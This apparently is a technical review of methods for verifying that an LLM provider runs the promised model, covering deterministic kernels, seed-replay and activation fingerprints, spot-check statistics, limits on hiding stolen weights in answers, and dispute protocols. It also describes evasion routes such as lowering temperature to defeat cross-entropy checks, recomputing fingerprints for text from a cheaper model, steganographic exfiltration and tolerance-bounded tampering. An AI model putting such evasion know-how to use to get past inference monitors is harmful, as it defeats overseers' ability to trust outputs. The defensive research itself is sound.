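Vosti matched in all 5,488 test comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly than vLLM and SGLang. In simulated sessions with long conversations, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve most of the largest models.

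### Kernels written by AI agents

Engineers increasingly use AI agents to write kernels, and usually accept a kernel if it is fast and its results match a reference within a tolerance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 131 published kernels of this kind. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those (23 per cent) violated it.

One attention kernel uses the batch size to decide how many pieces to split each sum into. Its formula would split the sum for a request with 100 pages of cached text into 64 pieces if the request ran alone, but into only 6 in a batch of 11 similar requests. The kernel could still pass an ordinary correctness test, because the results differ only by rounding.

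The researchers added two checks to three kernel-writing agents. The first looks for code where the batch size affects how sums are split. The second runs the same input in batches of different sizes and compares the outputs bit by bit. With these checks, the share of correct kernels with no confirmed violation rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept 91.8 per cent of their average speedup.

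On a separate set of 100 kernels known to violate batch invariance, the two checks together caught 92. The bit comparison alone caught 55, because it covered only a few batch sizes. So a verifier shouldn't assume a kernel is batch-invariant just because it passed a few tests.

### What a verifier gains

If inference is deterministic, a verifier can re-run a request and require the scores to match exactly, without choosing a tolerance. Comparing hashes also becomes practical, so the provider can publish a 32-byte hash of the scores with each answer and the verifier can recompute it later. An attacker can no longer pass off a changed token as a near tie, because honest runs never disagree.

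Exact comparison shows conclusively whether the bits match in each answer checked, but random spot checks can still miss a rare altered answer because they cover only some of the traffic.

Even ordinary kernels allow exact comparison if the provider keeps good enough records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this for situations such as a treaty between rival countries, where the owner of the computers may want to hide unreported work among rounding errors. Unmodified vLLM gave identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, quantisation, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size were the same. Changing the content of the other requests or using another card of the same model never changed the bits. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the provider only has to record the batch size at each step.

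This lets the provider use its fastest kernels, but the verifier has to reproduce each recorded batch size instead of running the request alone. A matching result also doesn't prove that the record is true. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave the same bits. A provider could use this to hide an extra request in the batch.

The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts the exact bits that several Nvidia GPUs would produce, and confirmed its predictions on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program adds numbers in the same order as each chip and uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's results for one type of exponential. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU.

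### When honest servers differ and altered ones agree

Even with batch invariance, rounding differs between GPU types and software versions. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, but minor firmware differences had no effect. One kernel for quantised models used atomic adds, so its results varied between identical runs. A mismatch may therefore mean that the provider installed an update and the verifier didn't. To interpret a mismatch, the verifier needs to know the server's exact configuration and have a matching reference implementation.

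Matching bits show that two systems did the same calculation on the inputs tested, but not that the calculation was correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. If an insider adds a malicious kernel to a shared compile cache and the verifier's reference loads the same file, both systems will give the same wrong answer.

A reference that reproduces the server's rounding also can't expose a backdoor that appears only after compilation, so a verifier needs two comparisons. An exact comparison can check whether the live server is running the approved software. Before approval, someone should also compare that software with an independent implementation, allowing for differences in rounding.

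A CPU program like Cankaya's can do part of both jobs. Its separately written code wouldn't contain a malicious kernel from the server's cache, so if that kernel corrupted the server's answers, the program's answers would differ. But the program would reproduce a backdoor in the weights that depends on the GPU's rounding.

### How much freedom to optimise remains

Vosti fixes its kernels, but the definition of determinism doesn't require this. Two different kernels can give the same bits if they perform the same rounding operations in the same order for each result. Engineers can therefore change which core computes which tile, where the data sits in memory and when the GPU fetches it without changing the bits. They can also merge kernels, as long as they keep every rounding step. If the original kernel rounds a result to 16 bits before the next operation, a merged kernel that keeps 32 bits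 will usually give a different, though more accurate, answer.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses this freedom in its V4 model. According to Qin and colleagues, one of the model's attention kernels assigns a single core to each request and works best when the GPU is full. Another spreads a request over several cores to reduce delays when the GPU isn't full. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits in the output.

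In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results still change because the server uses the batch to choose between kernels and set their parameters. Detent looks for the smallest set of values it must fix to prevent this, and tunes them before deployment. The table compares its cost with that of other approaches.

| Approach | Cost compared with ordinary serving | Measured by |
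|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels for vLLM | 62% more time | Thinking Machines |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% lower throughput | Gond and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant operators | Up to 74% lower throughput | *CoRun* |
| vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes | 1.67–10.3 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
| Detent, tuned for each load | 1.04–1.17 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
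| Ordinary kernels with recorded batch sizes | One extra number per step | Cankaya |

The tests used different models and hardware, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Detent's result, on models of 30 and 70 billion parameters running on several GPUs, suggests that most of the slowdown in earlier systems came from restricting the choice of kernels too much. Within one type of GPU, fixing the order of addition seems to leave enough choice of kernels for fast inference.

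Requiring every type of GPU to add numbers in the same order would slow inference much more. With 16-bit numbers, an A100's tensor cores add eight products at a time to a running total. Other GPU generations may group the products differently, and software can't change the order within an instruction. A common order would probably rule out some of the fastest instructions on each chip, so it makes more sense to have a separate order and reference for each type.

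With a fixed order, a verifier can also judge an unfamiliar kernel by checking whether it performs the same rounding operations as the approved one. Vosti's analyser can't yet prove this for two different kernels, but Qin and colleagues suggest extending it to do so. Such a proof would guarantee identical bits, whereas Volta and Racer prove equality only over the real numbers.

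## Can outputs be checked against a reference when the bits differ?

To compare outputs exactly, a verifier needs details of the server's configuration, which a customer who buys answers from several companies seldom has. The verifier can instead measure how far an answer departs from a reference implementation's output and check whether rounding alone could explain the difference.

Karvonen and colleagues use this hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider kept to the specification and that any differences come from harmless numerical noise. The verifier rejects it if a batch scores above the threshold calibrated on trusted machines. A score below the threshold shows that the batch looks no worse than honest ones, but it doesn't prove that the provider was honest.

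The reference implementation takes the prompt and the provider's finished answer as a single input and calculates which token it would have produced at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. If it generated its own answer instead, the two texts would soon have little in common after one different token. Processing the provider's answer also takes less GPU time, because a GPU typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

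### Replaying the random choice

Most services choose each token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a better chance. If a verifier has only the probabilities, one unlikely token is weak evidence of tampering, because untampered software sometimes produces them too. If the verifier also has the random seed, it can repeat the draw, which makes the choice almost predictable.

vLLM makes this choice with a method called Gumbel-Max. For every token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's score. It then returns the token with the highest total,

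zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Because of a mathematical property of the Gumbel distribution, token i wins with probability

e^(ℓᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(ℓⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

which is exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. The noise g depends only on the seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so their totals can differ only because their scores ℓ differ.

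Let t* be the token that the provider returned and t̂ the token with the highest total in the verifier's calculation. The researchers' method, Token-DiFR, gives the provider's token the score

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the two tokens are the same, δ is 0. If they differ, let e(t) be the difference between the provider's and the verifier's score for token t. An honest provider returns t* instead of t̂ only if

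e(t*) − e(t̂) > δ

This is the same condition as for near ties between two labels, except that the gap now includes the random noise. So δ is the smallest numerical difference that could explain the provider's choice.

Suppose a model is continuing "Tomorrow we expect" at temperature 1, and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Score ℓ | Noise g | Total z | δ if the provider returns it |
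|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| snow | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| fog | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The verifier expects "snow". If rounding on the provider's GPU raised the score for "rain" by 0.06 and lowered the score for "snow" by 0.05, the totals would be 2.36 and 2.35, and an honest provider would return "rain". "Fog" has a 12 per cent probability, so a verifier without the seed would have little reason to question it. With the seed, rounding could explain "fog" only if the errors in the scores for "fog" and "snow" differed by more than 2.1, which is far more than rounding normally causes.

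Samplers usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing. If the provider returns a token that the verifier discarded in its own calculation, δ is infinite, so the verifier caps δ before averaging it over a batch. In some of the experiments, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

The provider must not choose the seed after seeing the answer. Otherwise it could try many seeds until the genuine model produced the wording it wanted, and the replay would still match. The simplest protection is for the customer to send a seed with each request, which vLLM already allows.

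### What the token scores detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The reference setup ran vLLM on an Nvidia H200 with 16-bit weights. The legitimate variants used an A100, split the model across four GPUs, or ran Hugging Face's software.

The researchers then introduced faults one at a time: 4-bit weights, an FP8 attention cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the wrong seed. They also simulated a sampler that chose 1 per cent of tokens without using the model's scores. A real sampler fault at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks.

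On most honest servers, at least 98 per cent of tokens matched the reference exactly. Most tokens from the faulty servers also matched, 92 to 93 per cent with 4-bit weights and 76 to 85 per cent even with the wrong seed. At many positions one token is so much more likely than the rest that the noise rarely changes the choice. A short answer from a faulty server can therefore match perfectly, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens.

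The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999. This figure covers every threshold, including those that would cause too many false alarms. The table gives a stricter AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

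| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 attention cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

A verifier that tolerates few false alarms therefore needs more than 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights reliably, and thousands to detect an FP8 cache. It might need even more for an unfamiliar fault, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each known fault. They also drew each batch of tokens at random from many answers. Neighbouring tokens in one answer are less independent, so a single long answer may be weaker evidence than a random batch of the same size.

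### Checking without a seed

If the provider won't share its seeds, the verifier can use cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to each returned token. Output from a degraded model tends to be less probable under the reference model. Cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantisation, and a dishonest provider can easily defeat it by lowering the temperature. Using 4-bit weights makes the text slightly less probable, but a lower temperature makes it more probable, so the two effects can cancel. When the researchers lowered the temperature of the 4-bit models to 0.89, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the change because the altered token choices no longer fitted the seed.

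At temperature zero, the noise term disappears from zᵢ and the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token. Anyone who has the model's weights can then run Token-DiFR without a seed or any help from the provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

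Other tests need only the text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the similarity of the texts to test statistically whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* cites their finding that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers incompatible with the published weights. An undeclared change of precision could have the same effect, so the finding doesn't show that anyone tampered with those 11 services.

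Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test also compares distributions. It generates about 100 reference answers for each prompt and checks where the provider's answer ranks among them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

Model size also seems to affect what can be detected from text alone. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier using short sequences of characters detected 8-bit quantisation almost perfectly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did no better than chance on one with 8 billion. These tests suit customers who want to know roughly which model is answering, but they need many answers to estimate a distribution, so they are poorly suited to finding a single altered answer.

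### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Two models that return the same token may have computed quite different scores. To detect such differences, the verifier needs some of the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. The final layer of a typical model produces 4,096 or more of these per token, which is too much data to send for every token.

Activation-DiFR compresses this list by random projection. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the list. Each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. If the provider's list is a and the verifier's is â, they compute

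f = P·a and f̂ = P·â

and the provider sends the k numbers in f. The verifier's score is the distance between f and f̂. Each number in f mixes all D activations, so a change to any of them is likely to show up. On average, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of D/k, so with D = 4,096 and k = 8 the distance itself is typically about 23 times smaller. Distances caused by rounding and by faults shrink by about the same factor, so the verifier can still tell them apart.

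Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 by the stricter measure. Detecting an FP8 attention cache took about 16 tokens. The method doesn't depend on the sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its server to record the fingerprints.

TOPLOC, an earlier scheme, records only the largest activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that rounding affects these least. A small activation is often the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error can change it completely. When the researchers compared the 128 largest activations in each of 2,000 runs with a second calculation, 99.5 per cent had the same exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its scale.

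For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations as a polynomial that passes through all of them. Suppose it recorded only two, with the value 10 at position 3 and the value 4 at position 5. The line y = 19 − 3x passes through both points, so the provider sends 19 and −3. The verifier finds the two largest activations in its own calculation and puts their positions into the formula. If the positions are also 3 and 5, it gets 10 and 4 to compare with its own values. If one of them is 7 instead, the formula gives −2, which is unlikely to match the verifier's value there.

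With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic to avoid rounding, and storing the modulus takes another 2 bytes, for a total of 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations. The check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

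Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or misses in their tests. They told four models apart, detected three kinds of added instructions in the prompt, and caught servers that used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit. Honest runs passed on different GPUs and with different attention kernels. But they didn't test 4-bit weights or a compressed attention cache, and they warn that the margin between 16-bit and FP8 inference is small.

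Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect smaller changes such as quantisation. This doesn't contradict the original results, which mostly concerned larger changes. In Ong and colleagues' tests across GPUs and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed in an honest run, so with a threshold of 90, a faulty model could produce many more mismatches than an honest one and still pass.

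The problem seems to lie more in the thresholds than in the fingerprints. A classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same TOPLOC measurements detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR achieved the same accuracy with 25 to 75 per cent less data. Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token to detect an FP8 cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of at least 0.9999, compared with 0.75 for TOPLOC.

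### How honest variants hide small faults

A verifier that accepts several kinds of server has to set its threshold above the noise of the least consistent one. This hardly mattered for the two smaller models, because all the honest variants behaved alike, but Karvonen and colleagues' raw figures show that the variants differed for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the table, δ is the gap, and "discarded tokens" are those the verifier's sampler would have ruled out.

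| Server for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match | Gap that 1 token in 100 exceeds | Discarded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: same set-up as the reference | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest: four H200s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.11% |
| Honest: one A100 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Honest: Hugging Face's software | 95% | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| Faulty: temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| Faulty: FP8 attention cache | 96% | 0.52 | 0.40% |
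| Faulty: 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 1.14% |

The honest A100 had larger gaps than the server with the FP8 cache, and the server running Hugging Face's software had larger gaps than the one with 4-bit weights. A server set to the wrong sampling temperature matched the reference more often than the honest A100 did. But the faulty servers returned more discarded tokens, which probably helps the classifiers separate them from the honest ones.

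When the verifier accepted only servers with the same set-up as the reference, Token-DiFR detected every fault within a few thousand tokens. When the verifier also accepted the A100s and the four-GPU servers, Token-DiFR could not detect the wrong temperature, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed the mildest sampler fault, which sometimes chose at random between the top two tokens. Adding Hugging Face's software to the accepted set-ups made the FP8 cache hard to detect as well, so the main analysis excluded it.

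Combining the scores differently can recover some of the lost sensitivity. The mild sampler fault causes a few large gaps, which averaging over thousands of ordinary tokens hides. When the researchers kept only the largest 1 in 10,000 scores, they could separate this fault perfectly from normal sampling with 10,000 tokens. Cross-entropy still detected the wrong temperature, so they recommend running several detectors side by side. But each extra detector adds false alarms, so the verifier has to set all the thresholds together.

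The verifier can also set the noise band by choosing the largest fault it is willing to overlook. For example, it can measure how much the reference's outputs change with an FP8 cache and flag any server whose outputs differ by more than that. This avoids collecting samples from every kind of honest server, but the verifier can't detect an undeclared FP8 cache. *IMMACULATE* proposes comparing each run with an ideal full-precision calculation instead of with another server. Honest servers also differ from this ideal, so the verifier still has to decide how much difference is normal.

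### Raising alarms over weeks of traffic

A test that is reliable for one batch may cause constant false alarms in a service that runs all day. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest outputs from four models failed to match the reference. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 per cent of whole answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm triggered by the first highly suspicious token flagged nearly every honest sequence of 250 answers. The mismatch rate didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, so they recommend calibrating each combination of model and serving stack separately.

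Their own method accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. It first estimates how often honest answers contain a mismatch with a gap above some threshold, and takes a cautious upper limit q for this rate. The evidence starts at 1. After each answer, the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier chooses λ, the size of the bet, before looking at the answer. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and its absence halves it. If honest answers contain such a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the average factor is

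0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem by Jean Ville then guarantees that it will ever reach 200 with a probability of at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for an unlucky calibration, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent over the whole life of the monitor. On a faulty server with many more mismatches, the evidence can grow quickly. Starting from 1, four in a row would take it past 900.

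In the experiments, the monitor averaged the evidence for seven gap thresholds and never raised a false alarm. It detected small deliberate deviations on Qwen3-32B but missed slightly larger ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where about three times as many tokens from honest runs failed to match. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving stack resemble those used for calibration, so the verifier may have to recalibrate after a software update.

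### Genuine activations for text from another model

Matching activation fingerprints show that someone ran the promised model on the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate the text with a small, cheap model, then run the finished text through the promised model once and record the activations. The verifier would run the same text through the same model and get a match. TOPLOC (Ong et al.) acknowledges this gap, and Activation-DiFR has it too.

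Karvonen and colleagues argue that the trick saves nothing, because the provider still has to run the correct model. This is true if the provider generates text with a quantised version that needs nearly as much compute, but not if it uses a much smaller model, because reading finished text takes less compute than generating it. If reading takes a quarter as much compute as generating, and the small model needs a tenth as much as the large one, the provider uses 35 per cent of the compute that honest generation would take. Changing one sentence is even easier for an insider, because recomputing the fingerprints for a single edited answer takes almost no compute.

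Token-DiFR covers this gap, because text from another source won't fit the random draws that the seed produces. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, using activations to check the model's calculation and tokens to check the sampling.

### The chance that a spot check finds a rare change

Re-running every answer would be expensive, so verifiers check a random sample. If a verifier checks a fraction f of all answers and an attacker has altered m of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered answer is

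1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

| Altered answers | Checking 0.1% | Checking 1% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even light checking will therefore sample some of a cost-cutter's answers. But suppose a saboteur alters one answer in a million at a service that gives 10 million a day. Checking 1 per cent means re-running 100,000 answers a day, with only a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten altered ones. After 30 days the chance rises to 95 per cent, but by then 300 altered answers have gone out. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered answer, the verifier would have to check 95 per cent of the traffic.

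The verifier also has to recognise an altered answer it has sampled. If it does so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f·d)ᵐ. Averaging over a large batch makes d very small for a targeted change, because one altered token with a gap of 5 adds only 0.0005 to the average of 10,000 tokens.

Looking for single large gaps works better, but only if honest servers rarely produce them. On the honest A100, about 1 token in 1,000 had a gap above 4, or about one in every two 500-token answers, so a gap of 5 would hardly stand out. When the server had the same set-up as the reference, only about 1 token in 10,000 had a gap above 0.91, and the verifier's sampler discarded about another 1 in 10,000. A closely matched reference implementation therefore helps far more with detecting sabotage than with detecting cost-cutting.

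### Limiting what an attacker can hide in answers

An attacker who controls a server might smuggle out data, such as the model's weights, by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses seed-based checks to limit how much data can escape this way, and the limit doesn't depend on recognising any particular hiding method.

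At each position, the verifier accepts only tokens that rounding could plausibly explain. If it accepts n different tokens, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits. With only one acceptable token, it carries none. For a whole answer, the limit is the sum

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ n_L

where L is the number of tokens. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those had two, a 500-token answer could hide about 10 bits. An attacker with a free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could hide 17 bits in every token.

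For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that hidden data is limited to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing text. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Their paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) finds that an attacker who also chooses the prompts can double the amount of hidden data, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

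This limit helps protect model weights because they are enormous. It gives little protection to a small secret, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 26 answers at 10 bits each. Spot checks also work better against data theft than against sabotage. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day in 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 per cent of the messages carry stolen data, checking one message in 4,000 would include about 1,250 that do.

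The calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict which messages the verifier will check, since otherwise they would put the data in the others. It also assumes that the verifier's own server is secure and that a tamper-evident log records every prompt, answer and seed. Such a log would also let the verifier check any answer that someone questions, instead of relying on chance to select it.

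## Can a wrong result be traced to one operation?

A score for a whole answer can show that something went wrong, but not whether the fault is in a matrix multiplication, an attention kernel or the sampler. TAO, the system by Yao and colleagues that puts a model's operations into a canonical order before hashing the graph, can locate the fault. When two parties disagree about a result, TAO searches the graph for the first operation where their outputs differ by more than rounding could cause. Only that operation needs a final check. TAO doesn't require identical bits, so providers can use different GPUs and ordinary kernels.

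### What the provider commits to

Before the service starts, the model's owner hashes every weight tensor together with its number format, shape and memory layout, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. A second tree covers the computation graph. Each operation's hash includes its name, type and settings, and the operations that supply its inputs. The owner also commits to the numerical tolerances, so nobody can loosen them during a dispute.

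For each request, the provider runs the model normally and publishes the hash

H(weights root ‖ graph root ‖ H(input) ‖ H(output) ‖ settings)

The settings include the GPU type, the kernel versions, the number formats and a deadline for objections. A coordinator records the hash and holds a deposit from the provider. If nobody objects before the deadline, the result becomes final. The prototype uses an Ethereum test network as the coordinator, but a trusted organisation could do the same job.

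### Narrowing the dispute

Anyone with the model can run the same input and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than the tolerance, that person can become a challenger. The provider then cuts the graph into consecutive slices and publishes hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger runs the slices too and must pick the first one whose outputs differ too much, because later slices inherit the error even if the provider computed them correctly. By picking a slice, the challenger accepts everything before it, including that slice's inputs. The provider cuts the chosen slice again, and they repeat the process until one operation remains.

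Suppose a graph has 1,000 operations, the provider cuts it ten ways each time, and operation 437 is wrong. The challenger picks operations 401 to 500 in the first round, 431 to 440 in the second and 437 in the third. In general, V operations split N ways take

log V / log N

rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough here, whereas halving the graph each time would take ten. The graphs in Yao and colleagues' tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations and took 11 to 13 rounds with halving.

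The provider's original hash doesn't cover the intermediate results, so a dishonest provider could invent them during the dispute. But the invented values have to lead from the committed input to the committed output. If the output is wrong by more than the tolerances can explain, the result of at least one operation won't follow from its inputs.

Once only one operation remains, the challenger compares the provider's result with a worst-case rounding bound. If any number falls outside the bound, the coordinator can rule against the provider without a vote. If all the numbers fall inside, a committee reruns the operation and votes, using a tighter threshold. The losing side forfeits money from its deposit.

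### The worst case and the typical case

The worst-case bound comes from the IEEE-754 standard, which defines how floating-point numbers are rounded. When a computer adds two 32-bit numbers, it returns the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u, and u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. Adding three numbers from left to right therefore gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂)

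Multiplying out the brackets shows that x₁ and x₂ each pass through two roundings and x₃ through one. Ignoring the tiny product of δ₁ and δ₂, the error is at most

2u(|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|)

With n terms, no term passes through more than n − 1 roundings, so

error ≤ γ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

The denominator of γ accounts for the products of δs. The bound holds for any order of addition, including in kernels that group the sum differently, because no term goes through more than n − 1 roundings.

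For 4,096 terms with a size of about 1, the bound is almost exactly 1. The actual error is usually far smaller, because roundings up and down partly cancel and terms with opposite signs keep the running total small. If the signs are random, the typical error is, by a rough calculation, just under 0.0001, about 10,000 times smaller than the bound.

Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which assumes that rounding errors are independent and have a mean of zero. This bound grows with the square root of n instead of n and holds with at least 99.93 per cent probability. In this example it is about 0.06.

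TAO has similar formulas for about 36 common operations. For softmax, it follows the error through each step, from subtracting the maximum to the final division, and adds each step's rounding error. It doesn't carry bounds from one operation to the next, because in a deep network they would soon be too loose to be useful.

The researchers set the tighter thresholds by running 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and comparing every operation's output between each pair of GPUs. For each operation, they recorded the size of the differences at many percentiles, took the largest value found at each percentile, and tripled it.

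Limiting percentiles of the differences, as well as the maximum, makes a change harder to hide. Suppose at least half the numbers in a tensor must differ by no more than 0.000001, and none may differ by more than 0.0001. A provider who shifted every number by 0.00005 would stay within the maximum but exceed the limit for the median.

On the language models Qwen3-8B and BERT-large, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. On the image classifier ResNet-152, the errors and bounds were both around 0.00001. The researchers used a fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion, to measure the cost of disputes but not in the attack tests.

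### Attacks that stay within the tolerances

In the attack tests, the attacker knew the model, the input and all the tolerances. An optimisation program adjusted the intermediate results throughout the network to make the model output a chosen wrong token or label. After each step, the program reduced any change above the permitted limit to that limit. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of targets.

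| Check | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured thresholds, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The worst-case bound is the only one of these checks that requires no assumption about how errors are distributed, but it is too loose to protect a language model by itself. The thresholds stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms. With only 1,000 runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would matter in a service that handles millions of requests.

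We can also infer little about near ties from the 0 per cent figure. On Qwen3-8B, the permitted changes narrowed the gap between the original token and the target by about 0.8 on average. The attack failed because even the closest group of targets started about 18 behind. Near ties are common in ordinary text, as the measurements of speculative decoding showed, and a shift of 0.8 would probably flip many of them.

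### Whether small errors add up

Honest errors don't seem to accumulate. Yao and colleagues found that the average difference between GPUs stayed between about 0.000001 and 0.00001 from the start of the network to the end, apart from a few spikes. An attacker's changes can all push in the same direction, so they add up. Tripling the thresholds increased the average shift on Qwen3-8B from about 0.8 to about 2.1.

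Judging one operation at a time can fail when every operation stays within its own threshold. The search then can't find one at fault, and the committee would have to side with the provider even if the final scores had changed a lot.

Yao and colleagues suggest choosing among tokens with almost equal scores by a rule fixed in advance, such as one that uses a hash of public data, so that the provider can't choose the token it prefers. But the rule needs a cut-off for "almost equal", and a token close to the cut-off may qualify on one GPU and not on another.

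Backdoors that depend on rounding would pass as well, because every operation processes the malicious weights correctly.

### Matching fused kernels to the graph

The committed graph lists operations as PyTorch records them, but a fused kernel carries out several at once. Yao and colleagues accept fusion and reordered sums, because these change only the rounding. They exclude approximate maths functions and undeclared quantisation unless the owner commits to a separate graph for them.

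If a dispute narrows to an operation inside a fused kernel, the provider needs intermediate results that the server never stored. It could get them by running that slice again with separate kernels. These won't reproduce the fused kernel's output exactly, so the difference would appear at the last operation in the slice, whose threshold would have to allow for it.

Alternatively, the owner could list the fused kernel as a single operation and measure a threshold for it. The search would then stop at the fused kernel and couldn't show which part of it was wrong. A server that switches fusions on and off as the load changes, as vLLM does, would need a committed graph for each combination of fusions.

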